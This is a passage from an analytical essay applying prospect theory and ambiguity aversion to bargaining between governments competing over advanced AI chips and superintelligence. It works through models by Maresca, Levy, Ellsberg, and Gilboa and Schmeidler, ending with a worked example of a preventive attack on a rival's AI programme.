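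Maresca's first proposition generalises this result. If both sides regard the whole prize as their due, and β or δ is even slightly below 1, then unless one side is certain to win, there are some positive costs of conflict at which no bargain exists. If fighting cost nothing, for example, each side would concede about 41 per cent of the prize at the median values and even odds, much like the students who would give up $42 of the $100 at risk. The two concessions add up to 82 per cent, and a small enough cost of fighting can't make up the missing 18 per cent. In Fearon's model, by contrast, any positive cost creates a bargaining range.

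The proposition establishes only that such costs exist, and they may be very low. In one of Maresca's examples, where β is 0.95 and the other parameters are 1, there is no deal at even odds when war has a cost of 0.01, though a higher cost would make one possible.

Loss aversion alone can narrow the range of acceptable divisions but can't eliminate it. If β and δ are both 1, the range runs from p − cA/λ to p + cB/λ. At even odds and a cost of 0.1, a λ of 2.25 shrinks it from 40–60 per cent to about 46–54 per cent. Curvature can eliminate the range because it makes both sides risk-seeking about losses. Maresca concedes that this part of the result is unsurprising, since ordinary risk-seeking states would behave the same way. The median curvature is also mild, making half of the prize worth about 0.46 of the whole, as an r of 1.13 would.

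Maresca's more original finding is that probability weighting can close the bargaining range even if neither side has curved preferences. At even odds, each side acts as if its chance of losing were about 45 per cent, so the two chances add up to only about 91 per cent. As with a taste for risk, better information would not help, because both sides already know that the odds are even.

### Whether the costs of war also feel like losses

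Maresca multiplies the loss of any part of the prize by 2.25 but subtracts the costs of fighting without multiplying them. A side in the model therefore minds losing a province much more than suffering equivalent damage to its cities. Whether a deal exists in the example above depends on this difference in weighting.

The difference in value between total defeat and total victory is 1 in Fearon's model but 2.25 in Maresca's, so a war cost of 0.1 is only about 4 per cent of that difference in Maresca's model and represents a much less painful war. If the costs are also felt as losses, and so count 2.25 times, each side will concede up to about 51 per cent of the prize. A narrow range of deals then becomes possible again, with each side getting between 49 and 51 per cent.

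A fuller calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that fighting leaves the winner 0.1 below its reference point and the loser 1.1 below. In Tversky and Kahneman's version of the theory, the weights in a gamble with only losses add up to 1, so defeat gets a weight of about 0.45 and the costly victory gets 0.55. Each side will then concede up to about 52 per cent.

With the median values and even odds, there is no settlement that both sides prefer to war if war costs each side less than about 9 per cent of the difference between total defeat and total victory. Curvature and weighting each account for about half of that threshold. In Maresca's units the threshold is about 0.2, so the model may seem to explain wars twice as costly as it does.

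Maresca's choice may still suit some leaders. A leader who has already budgeted for a war may regard its costs as an expense rather than a loss, and one who is safe in a bunker may hardly feel them. But a government would surely regard the destruction of its power stations or data centres as a loss. The median values best fit a fight that does little damage, such as covert sabotage of a rival's AI programme, if both sides expect it to stay limited.

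Psychologists also dispute how general loss aversion is. *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* reviews evidence that it may depend on the circumstances rather than being a fundamental regularity. This does limited damage to Maresca's argument, because curvature and weighting close the range. However, if λ were 1, a cost of 0.1 would exceed the 9 per cent threshold, and two sides with the other median values could settle.

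Maresca claims that conflict can occur without any commitment problem, but the model covers only fixed divisions of the prize. Two evenly matched sides that weigh losses in this way should prefer a binding coin toss to a war, as should Powell's risk-acceptant states.

### How much each side must feel entitled to

Few governments think everything in dispute is already theirs. Maresca's fuller model allows each side to have any reference point, so a settlement can be a gain for one side and a loss for the other. The table uses the median values, even odds and a cost of 0.1. For simplicity, it follows Maresca in applying the students' loss weighting to gains as well. A deal is possible if each side needs no more than half of the prize.

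| Share each side regards as its due | Share each needs in Maresca's set-up | Share each needs if costs also count as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 19% |
| 50% | 36% | 31% |
| 80% | 48% | 42% |
| 90% | 52% | 46% |
| 100% | 55% | 49% |

Two sides that each felt entitled to 80 per cent of the prize could still reach a deal. In Maresca's set-up, the range of deals both would accept disappears only when each feels entitled to more than about 86 per cent. If the costs of war also count as losses, the range never disappears. With ordinary levels of bias, then, every division fails only if both sides make extreme claims and the costs of war are low.

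Maresca's second proposition is that as any two of the three biases become extreme, the smallest share a side will accept approaches its reference point, whatever the odds. If the two sides' reference points add up to even slightly more than the whole prize, sufficiently strong biases will therefore leave no deal, even if war is very costly.

The two sides' claims don't have to conflict either. In one of Maresca's examples, one side thinks it is due nothing and the other thinks it is due 90 per cent, yet at some odds no division satisfies both. The first side treats any share as a gain and demands what it could expect to win by fighting. The second would rather gamble than give up that much. This example requires a β of 0.55, much stronger curvature than the median student showed.

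Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, had also added prospect theory to Fearon's model and shown that bargaining could fail even when both sides had complete information. Butler considers four kinds of reference point against which a side might judge a settlement: what it would win given its power, an equal share, some version of the status quo, or a demand for everything.

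*Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* emphasises that it matters which standard each side uses to judge its due. If both judge by power, or both by equality, their claims add up to the whole prize. But if a strong side judges by power and a weak one by equality, their claims exceed it. With the median values and a cost of 0.1, suppose that one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning and regards 80 per cent of the prize as its due, while its rival regards half as its due. If both were risk-neutral, the strong side would need 70 per cent and the weak one 10 per cent. Instead they need about 65 and 20 per cent, so the weak side's belief in equality doubles what it insists on, but they can still settle.

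### A reference point at the status quo

Loss aversion encourages peace when both sides see the existing division as neither a gain nor a loss. Each side could then win its rival's share in a war or lose its own, and the possible loss counts for more. If each side holds half of the prize, the odds are even and a fight costs 0.1, the median values give a bargaining range of about 36 to 64 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for risk-neutral states. Without loss aversion, the other two biases would narrow the range to about 43 to 57 per cent.

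The effect can be larger after a shift in power. Suppose A holds 80 per cent of the world's advanced chips and B holds 20 per cent, but B has caught up enough to have an even chance in a fight. A risk-neutral B would demand at least 40 per cent of the chips. If B instead measures gains and losses from its present 20 per cent, it will settle for about 22 per cent, because it could lose its present share by fighting. A would give up far more than this to avoid a war, so the two have plenty of room to agree.

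Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, objects to the common phrase "status quo bias" because people are biased towards their reference point. This bias stabilises the existing order only if the existing order is their reference point. A government that compares the present with a better past, or with a future it expected, will take risks to change things.

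Reference points may also move at different speeds, since people get used to gains almost at once but accept losses slowly. Levy infers that a state that has recently gained something will take excessive risks to keep it, while the state that lost it will take excessive risks to get it back. Both may therefore regard the same thing as their own, and their claims could add up to far more than the prize even if neither is unusually greedy.

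### The leader's lead and the laggard's decline

A country that leads in AI might come to regard its lead as a possession, even if it has led for only a few years. Its government would then see an equal division of computing power as a surrender. The country that is behind might compare its position with the one it held before export controls cut off its supply of chips, or with the parity it had expected to reach by now. It would see the same division as only getting back what it had lost.

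These attitudes don't necessarily prevent a deal. With the median values and even odds, a leader that thinks the whole prize belongs to it needs about 55 per cent to settle, while a laggard that thinks it is owed half needs about 36 per cent. They can agree on any division that gives the leader between 55 and 64 per cent. But if the laggard thinks it is owed 80 per cent, perhaps because it expected to dominate the technology itself, it needs about 48 per cent, and no division satisfies both.

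Control over superintelligence is a harder case than chips because nobody has it yet, so no existing division can serve as a reference point. Governments may instead judge a settlement by what they expect to win. If each expected to come first, each might feel that a treaty would take sole control away from it. A government that knew it was behind would find it harder to expect that, and one that had never counted on winning could regard any guaranteed share as a gain.

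A laggard's recovery could also rule out a deal that both sides would previously have accepted. In another of Maresca's examples, β is 0.6, λ is 2, δ is 0.8 and each side's cost is 0.3. When one side has a 10 per cent chance of winning, both sides would accept a deal that gives it between about 2 and 13 per cent of the prize. When its chance rises to 40 per cent, it needs at least 43 per cent, but its rival will concede no more than 38 per cent. This can happen even if neither side fears a further shift in power, unlike preventive war in Fearon's account. But the example assumes that each side regards the whole prize as its own, and that both sides' sensitivity to losses diminishes much faster than the median student's.

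Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, applies a similar idea to the side that expects to lose ground. The prospect of loss makes that side more willing to take risks and makes it care more about the future, a reaction Movsisyan calls reactive resolve. Even minor territorial concessions are hard to obtain without force, so Movsisyan doubts that such a state would give up a strategic asset in small steps, as Fearon's argument allows. A leader in AI might likewise refuse to hand over chips one shipment at a time, even though no single shipment would matter much.

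Diminishing sensitivity is another reason to doubt gradual concessions. The first part of a loss hurts most, so if a government judges each concession separately, ten losses of 5 per cent hurt about 32 per cent more in total than a single loss of 50 per cent. A gradual transfer may therefore be harder for the government to accept, even if it is safer for the balance of power.

A government's reference point would be difficult to establish. Levy gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait in 1990 and refused to leave despite American threats. He may have come to regard Kuwait as his, so that withdrawal felt like a loss. Or his reference point may still have been his position before the invasion, which he found so intolerable that he considered the risk of war acceptable. His refusal fits both accounts. Unless analysts can identify the reference point from separate evidence, prospect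 theory can explain almost any decision after the event. The calculations above also need a meaningful scale for control over AI, and O'Neill's objection casts doubt on whether there is one.

Levy warns against treating a government's collective frame as if it belonged to one mind. The theory applies most directly where one leader dominates. Elsewhere, a calm president might still act as if they were loss-averse if voters punished losses more than they rewarded gains. Like Goemans and Fey's leaders, that president would be driven by fear of losing office, but the explanation of why supporters react as they do would be different.

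### Can a choice that depends on its description be rational?

With the median values, even odds and a cost of 0.1, a leader who treats owning the whole prize as the neutral point will fight if offered 45 per cent of it. The same leader will accept anything above about 31 per cent if they treat owning none of it as neutral. The odds, costs and possible outcomes are the same in both cases. If an adviser could move the leader from one view to the other by rewording a briefing, whether the leader fought or settled would depend on that wording.

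Theories of rational choice normally rule this out because they assume invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In the usual example of a violation, more patients choose a medical treatment when doctors say that 90 per cent survive than when they say that 10 per cent die. According to Levy, such effects contradict expected utility theory and probably most conventional ideas of rationality, although some theorists have proposed weaker standards that allow them.

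A stable reference point is easier to defend. Levy points out that if a government always judges settlements against the same status quo, an S-shaped utility curve can represent its attitude to losses. Its preferences are then consistent, even if unusual. Probability weighting still departs from expected utility theory, but Levy notes that some broader versions of rational choice permit it.

Movsisyan also presents reactive resolve as compatible with rational choice. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, objects to this kind of combination, arguing that actors in a model can't be called rational if they systematically depart from rational choice. The disagreement is partly about what "rational" means. It matters more whether the leader's preference would survive considering both descriptions together. If a government did this and still preferred to fight for what it had, it might be reckless,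 but its preference would not be the result of confusion. If seeing the alternative description would change its mind, it is making a mistake by its own standards, and its war would be hard to call rational.

Davis expects governments to behave more rationally, and so make fewer such mistakes, when competition threatens their survival, when they share beliefs about causes and can get information easily, and when domestic institutions correct individual errors. A contest over advanced AI might meet the first condition but not the second, since governments disagree about what the technology will do. Competition also makes governments more rational partly by eliminating states that choose badly, which would happen too late to improve the decision in a contest that occurs only once.

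### Whether a new description could restore a deal

If conflicting reference points cause a dispute, changing them might resolve it. Maresca argues that disclosing private information or making promises more credible would fail in such a case, because neither would change what the two sides regard as theirs. A modest change in reference points could be enough. In Maresca's set-up, two sides with the median values could reach a deal once each regarded less than about 86 per cent as its due, so neither would have to accept that it deserves only half. If the leader continued to claim everything, they could reach a deal once the laggard's claim fell below about 73 per cent.

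Levy suggests that negotiators may try to present a rival's concession as a gain the rival would forgo rather than a loss. For AI, this favours limiting the growth of a country's chip stock over making it transfer chips it already has. A leader that refused to hand over existing chips might accept a smaller share of the chips that factories will produce over the next five years. Levy also expects states to cooperate more easily over dividing gains than losses, and a fast-growing stock of chips would give them gains to divide. The same reasoning favours an early deal, before either government has become used to a lead.

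But reframing can also make bargaining harder. Each side gains by convincing its rival that its own concessions are painful losses that deserve compensation. A government that secretly regarded half the prize as a good result would have a reason to insist that everything belonged to it. If the rival dismissed a sincere claim as a tactic, the two could fight because of private information about reference points. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) studied how such disputes escalate in the laboratory in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation*.

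Officials may also manipulate one another. Levy observes that members of a government sometimes bargain over which reference point to use, and that someone who already wants a policy may choose the description that supports it. An official who favoured an attack could describe a treaty as the surrender of national primacy, while a colleague who opposed the attack could describe the same treaty as a guarantee against defeat. Their descriptions would then result from their preferences, so a negotiator who supplied a better description would change little.

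A settlement could become more secure with time if both governments came to regard the new division as normal. Loss aversion would then discourage each from risking its share. The side that had conceded more would probably take longer to adjust, so it might still be tempted to recover its losses in the first years. During those years, the settlement would depend more on inspections and the balance of power.

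## Ambiguity about who would win a fight

So far we have assumed that both states know the odds of a fight. A government thinking about sabotaging a rival's AI programme would more likely have a range of estimates of those odds and no good way to choose among them. Two states with the same range may agree easily if each focuses on the worst estimate for itself, or not at all if each focuses on the best.

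### Betting on unknown odds

The box of red and black balls in an undisclosed mixture comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, informally asked people to compare a $100 bet on such a box with the same bet on a box holding 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Most didn't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the box with known contents. No set of probabilities can explain this. If they avoided betting on red in the unknown box because they thought red less than 50 per cent likely, they should have preferred that box for a bet on black. A small minority chose the unknown box for both colours.

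Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information as well as the odds they infer from it. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce or unreliable, but also when it is plentiful and experts disagree. His examples of ambiguous prospects include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which would be part of a fight over advanced AI.

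Some writing on war also uses "ambiguity" for unclear alliance commitments. *Ambiguity causes conflict* gives the example of Britain, which avoided saying before 1914 whether it would fight alongside France. German leaders thought it probably wouldn't, while the French expected it to, so the two sides had different estimates of who would win. Fearon's model already covers such disagreements. Britain's silence would have created ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense if both governments had concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of British help.

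### From the worst case to the best case

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, published 1989) gives a precise rule, called maxmin, for the cautious majority. A decision maker works out each option's expected value under every estimate in their set of priors, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The unknown urn might contain no red balls or no black ones, so under this rule a bet on either colour is worth nothing, and the urn with known contents is better.

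Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. They agree that A's chance of winning a war is between 0.3 and 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Both are risk-neutral and judge a war by their own worst case. A's worst case is a 0.3 chance of winning, so A values fighting at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B's worst case is also a 0.3 chance, because A's chance could be as high as 0.7, so B values fighting at 0.2 too. Each will accept a share of 0.2 or more, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If both knew the odds were even, it would run only from 0.4 to 0.6.

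If both states judge a fight by the best case instead, each acts as if it had a 70 per cent chance of winning and values a fight at 0.6. Their demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both, even though they have the same information and the same set of priors, and neither is risk-seeking.

Most people probably fall between these extremes. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes a rule that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, in which a decision maker takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best case. Xia pictures this as a game between two selves, one of which goes by the best case and the other by the worst. Let a be the weight on the worst case. If A's chance of winning lies between a low estimate L and a high estimate H, with a spread of D = H − L, then a fight is worth

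aL + (1 − a)H − cA = H − aD − cA

to A. B's best case is that A's chance is only L, so a fight is worth 1 − L − aD − cB to B. Together the two states demand 1 + D − 2aD − cA − cB. Subtracting this from the whole prize gives the width of the bargaining range:

cA + cB + (2a − 1)D.

| Weight on the worst case (a) | Value of a fight to each side | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20–0.80 |
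| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40–0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 only |
| 0 | 0.6 | none |

With a spread of 0.4 and war costs of 0.1 for each state, no settlement is acceptable to both when a, the weight each puts on its worst case, falls below 0.25. States that weight the worst and best cases equally behave as if they knew the odds were even. Greater caution widens the range of acceptable settlements, and most of Ellsberg's respondents were cautious. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) likewise expect states on average to be prudent when the outcome of a war is more uncertain.

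Hope can close the range only if the spread of estimates is greater than the two sides' combined costs. If A's chance lay between 0.4 and 0.6 and each side's cost were slightly above 0.1, even two states that considered only the best case could settle. The danger is greater when the costs are small relative to the prize. Suppose each side's cost is 0.02 and A's chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, which is plausible for a contest over a technology that nobody has built. The range then closes once a falls below 0.475, so a slight tilt towards the best case is enough. A slight tilt towards the worst case widens the range considerably. With a at 0.6, it is 0.20 wide, compared with 0.04 if both states knew the odds.

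If the two states have different weights, the average of those weights determines the width of the range of divisions both would accept. In the original example, a fully hopeful A would demand at least 60 per cent of the prize and a fully cautious B would accept as little as 20 per cent, so they could agree on any division that gave A between 60 and 80 per cent. A cautious state can therefore prevent a war that the other would be glad to fight, though the cautious state will get a poor deal.

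Caution about unknown odds can also offset a taste for risk. Two states with r = 2 each insist on about 63 per cent of the prize when they know the odds are even. If they know only that A's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and both use maxmin, each values a fight at 0.2 and needs a share of √0.2, or about 45 per cent. A government that would gamble at known odds might therefore settle because it can't work out the odds.

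Better intelligence about who would win therefore narrows the range of deals that two maxmin states would accept, but it can make a deal possible between two states that go by the best case. If inspections narrowed the estimates to between 0.45 and 0.55, the range for the maxmin states would shrink from 0.20–0.80 to 0.35–0.65. They could still reach a deal, but a state that had accepted a quarter of the prize would now want more. The two best-case states, which had no acceptable deal before, would now have a range of 0.45–0.55.

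### Optimists who agree about the odds

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that crises usually end in war when the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) shows how this can happen in a model like Fearon's. Suppose B knows whether it is strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance, but A doesn't. Fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize. A can offer B 60 per cent of the prize, which B will accept either way, or 20 per cent, which B will accept only if it is weak. A expects to do better with the smaller offer if it thinks the chance that B is strong is less than two thirds. If A makes that offer and B is strong, they fight, although both would have preferred any deal that gave B between 60 and 80 per cent.

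Two ambiguity-seeking states make the same demands as two states that each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, but they have no disagreement about the odds to resolve. Ellsberg distinguishes a pessimist, who expects the worst, from a conservative person, who doesn't expect it but acts as if it were more likely than their best estimate. Similarly, a hopeful government can admit that its best estimate of winning is 50 per cent and still act as if it were 70 per cent.

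In principle, a side bet would show whether a government was optimistic because it expected to win or because it was ambiguity-seeking. Suppose A were offered a prize that it would receive only if B won the war. If A expected to win 70 per cent of the time, it would value this offer at 30 per cent of the prize. An ambiguity-seeking government would value it at 70 per cent, like the minority of Ellsberg's respondents who preferred the unknown urn whether they were betting on red or black.

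The difference matters for diplomacy. In Slantchev and Tarar's example, B could prevent the war by proving that it was strong. Two ambiguity-seeking states could share all their secrets and still fight, unless the secrets narrowed the range of estimates. With costs of 0.1 each, two states that considered only the best case would have to narrow the spread from 0.4 to below 0.2 to avoid war. An ordinary optimist who sees a rival preparing for war also has reason to wonder what the rival knows, whereas an ambiguity-seeking state learns nothing from its rival's willingness to fight if it already knows that the rival shares its estimates and attitude.

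A coin toss would not satisfy these states either. Two risk-neutral states that go by the best case would value a binding toss for the whole prize at 0.5 and a war at 0.6, whereas two states with r = 2 would prefer the toss. The risk-neutral states are attracted by the chance that their true odds are much better than even, which a fair coin removes. They would need a lottery with unknown odds, such as a draw from an urn with somewhere between 30 and 70 red balls in a hundred, which each would value at 0.7. A race with rules might serve the same purpose, since nobody knows the odds of winning it, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

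Such a war is harder to defend than one between two states that simply like risk. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that a trade both parties want is still suspect if no single belief about the odds could make them both want it. They have in mind people who bet on the price of oil because they assign different probabilities to a rise, so at least one of them must be wrong.

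The same test works for a war. With costs of 0.1, a risk-neutral A gains by fighting instead of accepting a share x only if its chance of winning is above x + 0.1, and B gains only if A's chance is below x − 0.1. These conditions can't both hold, so whatever the real odds are, at least one of the hopeful states would do better on average by accepting the division. Two states with r = 2 pass the test, because at even odds each prefers the fight to half of the prize.

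### Cautious states with an estimate in common

Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, ask why people bet so little. In the standard theory, any two people who assign different probabilities to an event can find a bet that both want to make, yet most disagreements lead to no bet. Billot and colleagues suggest that people often decline because they know too little about the odds, and they prove that cautious people will not bet against each other if their sets of priors overlap.

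The theorem assumes that there is one good, such as money, and that its total amount is the same whatever happens. It also assumes that each person is risk-averse and follows the maxmin rule. Each person's set of priors includes its end points and every estimate in between, and no estimate in it gives any possible event zero probability. People can divide the total so that each person's share is the same however events turn out. If their sets have at least one estimate in common, every such division is efficient, meaning that no bet could make one person better off without making another worse off. Otherwise, some bet will make the people who take part in it better off.

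A shared estimate rules out betting because people can replace any bet with a division that guarantees each person their average winnings under that estimate. The averages add up to the total, so this division is possible. A maxmin person judges the bet by whichever estimate is worst, so they value it at no more than its expected utility under the shared estimate. A risk-averse person in turn likes the average at least as much as a gamble with that average. Nobody loses from the change, and anyone who was bearing risk gains.

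A war resembles a bet that destroys part of the stakes, so the argument applies even more strongly. The destruction is enough to make risk-neutral states prefer the certain division, so the states don't need to be risk-averse. They don't need identical beliefs either. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is between 0.5 and 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is between 0.2 and 0.5. Their ranges overlap only at 0.5, but if each would lose 10 per cent of the stakes' total value by fighting, whoever wins, both prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent. Billot and colleagues describe such people as in a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing.

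The two sides can settle even if there is a gap between their two sets of estimates, as long as the gap is no larger than the combined costs of war. If A's lowest estimate of its chance of winning were 0.6 and B's highest estimate of A's chance were 0.45, A would demand 0.50 of the prize and B 0.45. These demands total 0.95, so they could still settle. Dominiak, Eichberger and Lefort (2012), in *Agreeable trade with optimism and pessimism*, extend related results on betting to people who are partly optimistic about unknown odds.

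Two of the premises may not hold for advanced AI. The total might depend on who wins, for example if one government would handle the technology more safely than the other, and there could then be a reason to gamble besides betting on the winner. There may also be no certain division to accept. If neither state knew how likely a treaty was to last, their caution might make them reluctant to sign it as well as to fight.

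### Whether it is rational to plan for the worst

Gilboa and Schmeidler defend maxmin by deriving it from five conditions on a person's choices. Three are common in theories of choice: the person can rank all the options consistently, their preferences have no sudden jumps, and they never prefer an option that is worse whatever happens. A fourth is that if they prefer one gamble to another, they still do when a coin toss might replace either gamble with the same fixed outcome. Standard theory requires this even if the replacement is another gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this stronger condition ignores hedging, since the replacement gamble may offset the uncertainty in one option but not the other.

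The last condition is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles never dislikes a mixture of them. For example, a bet on red and a bet on black in the unknown urn are both ambiguous, but anyone who tosses a coin to choose the colour has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. People whose choices meet all five conditions act as if they followed maxmin with some set of priors. Reversing the last condition produces the best-case rule. People who follow that rule dislike hedges, which is why two hopeful states turn down the coin toss.

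Maxmin conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made central to the standard theory. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on events in which both give the same result. Ellsberg tested this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Adding the same prize for yellow to both bets reversed their choice. Many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to these answers after Ellsberg explained the conflict.

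A defender of Savage's theory would say that the bad possibilities already count towards a person's best estimate, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg replied that someone might trust a best guess enough to bet pennies on it but want more protection when the stakes are high. The cautious rule favours options whose value doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. He saw no obvious reason to think that people who follow it do worse in the long run.

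But he also thought considering only the worst case would be too cautious, because it ignores the evidence for one estimate over another. Suppose most of A's intelligence points to a 60 per cent chance of victory, but one doubtful report puts it at 30 per cent. Under maxmin, A values a fight at 0.2 as long as it keeps the lower estimate in its set. A rival that knew this could offer A a fifth of the prize, and A would accept.

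Ellsberg instead proposed averaging the worst case and the best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more confident someone is in it. If A's best estimate is 50 per cent, its worst case is 30 per cent, and the estimate gets a quarter of the weight, a fight is worth 0.25 rather than 0.2. If the estimate gets three quarters of the weight, a fight is worth 0.35. A supporter of maxmin could reply that the set of priors need not contain every conceivable estimate, and that A should drop the 30 per cent figure if it doesn't take the report seriously. This makes the rule more sensible, but the difficulty is then deciding which estimates to keep.

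Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, raise the more serious objection that people who dislike ambiguity may fail to carry out their own plans. Before the draw from Ellsberg's three-coloured urn, a maxmin person prefers "black or yellow", which wins two thirds of the time, to "red or yellow", which may win only a third of the time. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow and can choose again, they switch to the bet they had rejected, because the chance of red is now at least a third while the chance of black might be zero. Someone who foresees this switch may refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free.

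The same thing could happen in a crisis. Suppose B protects its data centres with one of two defence systems, and A knows each is equally likely. A's chances of winning against the two systems add up to 100 per cent, and each lies between 30 and 70 per cent, but A doesn't know which system is weaker. Its overall chance is therefore exactly 50 per cent, and a fight is worth 0.4 if fighting has a cost of 0.1. If a spy then reports which system B has, A's chance could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, so under maxmin a fight is worth only 0.2.

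A would have refused 30 per cent of the prize before the spy's report but accepts that share afterwards, whichever system the spy names. A might prefer not to read the report, and B might reveal its system to make A more willing to settle. If A were ambiguity-seeking, the same disclosure would raise the value of a fight to 0.6 and could make war more likely.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find such behaviour absurd. They also say that people who dislike ambiguity may let money they have already spent affect their decisions, or choose options that are worse whatever happens. They propose that a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone has explained its consequences, and they expect people to be embarrassed by choices like these.

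Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts this test but denies that everyone would fail it. People with some attitudes to ambiguity can't both stick to their plans and judge each decision only by what can still happen. They have to give something up, and what they give up is a matter of preference. Siniscalchi agrees that failing to foresee one's own change of mind is irrational, because it can lead to choices that are worse whatever happens. But someone who does foresee it and refuses information does so only because they can't bind themselves to their original plan. If they could, they would welcome the information. This is a good defence of an individual's consistency, but it is less reassuring about governments, which would be turning away intelligence in the middle of a crisis.

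To explain Ellsberg's results, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people learn in everyday life to be wary of unknown odds, because someone else may be able to manipulate them, and then carry the habit over to urns that nobody has rigged. On this view, caution is a mistake in the laboratory but sensible against an opponent who can change the odds.

In a war, a rival that can hide its defences or change its tactics will try to push A's chance of winning towards the bottom of the range. Ellsberg thought that people who go by the best case might have a rationale similar to that of cautious people. This may be true for bets on an urn, but it is much less convincing when the enemy can partly control the true odds.

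## Ambiguity about whether a settlement would hold

Uncertainty about who would win makes cautious states more willing to settle, but only if they can rely on the settlement. A government may be just as unsure whether its rival would keep a treaty on advanced AI, and its caution then makes it less willing to sign. If peace is harder to predict than war, two cautious states with the same beliefs may have no deal that both prefer to fighting.

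### When caution favours a fight

Suppose A and B, two risk-neutral parties, are dividing a prize worth 1. Both know there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them will secretly break the deal and take everything, but they have no idea which. A fight has even odds and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so it is worth 0.4 to each.

Under maxmin, A judges the deal by the estimate least favourable to A, which is that any cheat will be B. For A, a share x is then worth only 0.7x, because A keeps it 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gets nothing. A therefore demands at least 0.4/0.7, or about 57 per cent of the prize. B reasons the same way and demands as much, so no division satisfies both.

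If both sides thought they were equally likely to cheat, A would have a 15 per cent chance of taking everything and a 15 per cent chance of losing everything. A share of x would be worth 0.7x + 0.15 to A, so A would need only about 36 per cent to settle. Any division that gave A between 36 and 64 per cent would suit both sides.

The numbers are only an illustration, but the reasoning gives a general condition. Let q be the chance that one side breaks the deal, and let A's chance of winning a fight lie between L and H, with a spread of D = H − L. In the worst case, a fight is worth L − cA to A and 1 − H − cB to B, while a settlement is worth (1 − q)x to A and (1 − q)(1 − x) to B. The two sides' settlements add up to 1 − q and their fights to 1 − D − cA − cB. No division can satisfy both when

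q > cA + cB + D.

Settlement fails when the chance of a broken deal exceeds the joint losses from fighting plus the spread of estimates about the fight.

| Spread of estimates about the fight (D) | Highest q that allows a deal if each side's cost is 0.1 | Highest q that allows a deal if each side's cost is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 44% |

Uncertainty about who would win a fight therefore offsets uncertainty about whether a settlement would hold. If A's chance of winning could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, each side would value a fight at only 0.2 and would settle for about 29 per cent of the prize, even if the risk of cheating stayed the same.

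The result also depends on how cautious the states are. If each puts weight a on its worst case and 1 − a on its best case, a deal is impossible only when (2a − 1)(q − D) exceeds the joint costs. In the original example, a has to exceed about 0.83, which is close to pure maxmin. But if the prize is so valuable that fighting costs each side only 0.02, a weight above 0.57 is enough.

Each state in the example acts as if the other will be the one to cheat, and they can't both be right. With an equal division, each state does better by fighting only if there is less than a one in six chance that it would be the cheat itself. Whatever the real odds, at least one of them would gain on average by keeping the peace. A war between these cautious states is therefore open to the same criticism as a war between two states that judge their options by the best case.

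A further difficulty is that governments usually know their own plans. If A knew it would keep its word and B couldn't tell, the two would have different information, which can already lead to war in Fearon's model. The example works better for a treaty meant to last for decades, because the treaty would outlast the leaders who signed it, and a government may itself not know what its successors would do. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect a country to grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

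The states fight in this example only because a commitment problem is combined with an attitude to ambiguity. If they could enforce the treaty, q would be 0 and maxmin would not prevent a settlement. If they could put a single probability on who would cheat, one state's expected gain from cheating would equal the other's expected loss, so some division would still be worth more to both than a fight.

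### Attacking a rival's AI programme

The fight may be an attack meant to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, uses "preventive attack" to mean any forceful attempt to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. An attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power lines, AI models or the people who build the models.

Suppose B is deciding whether to attack A's programme. If B waits, it keeps a position worth 0.5 unless A gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it against B, which would leave B with 0. B's analysts put the chance of this anywhere between 0 and 30 per cent. An attack that stopped the programme would leave B with 0.4 after its losses. In the worst case, a 30 per cent chance, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so a maxmin government attacks. A government that used the middle estimate of 15 per cent would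 value waiting at about 0.43 and would not attack.

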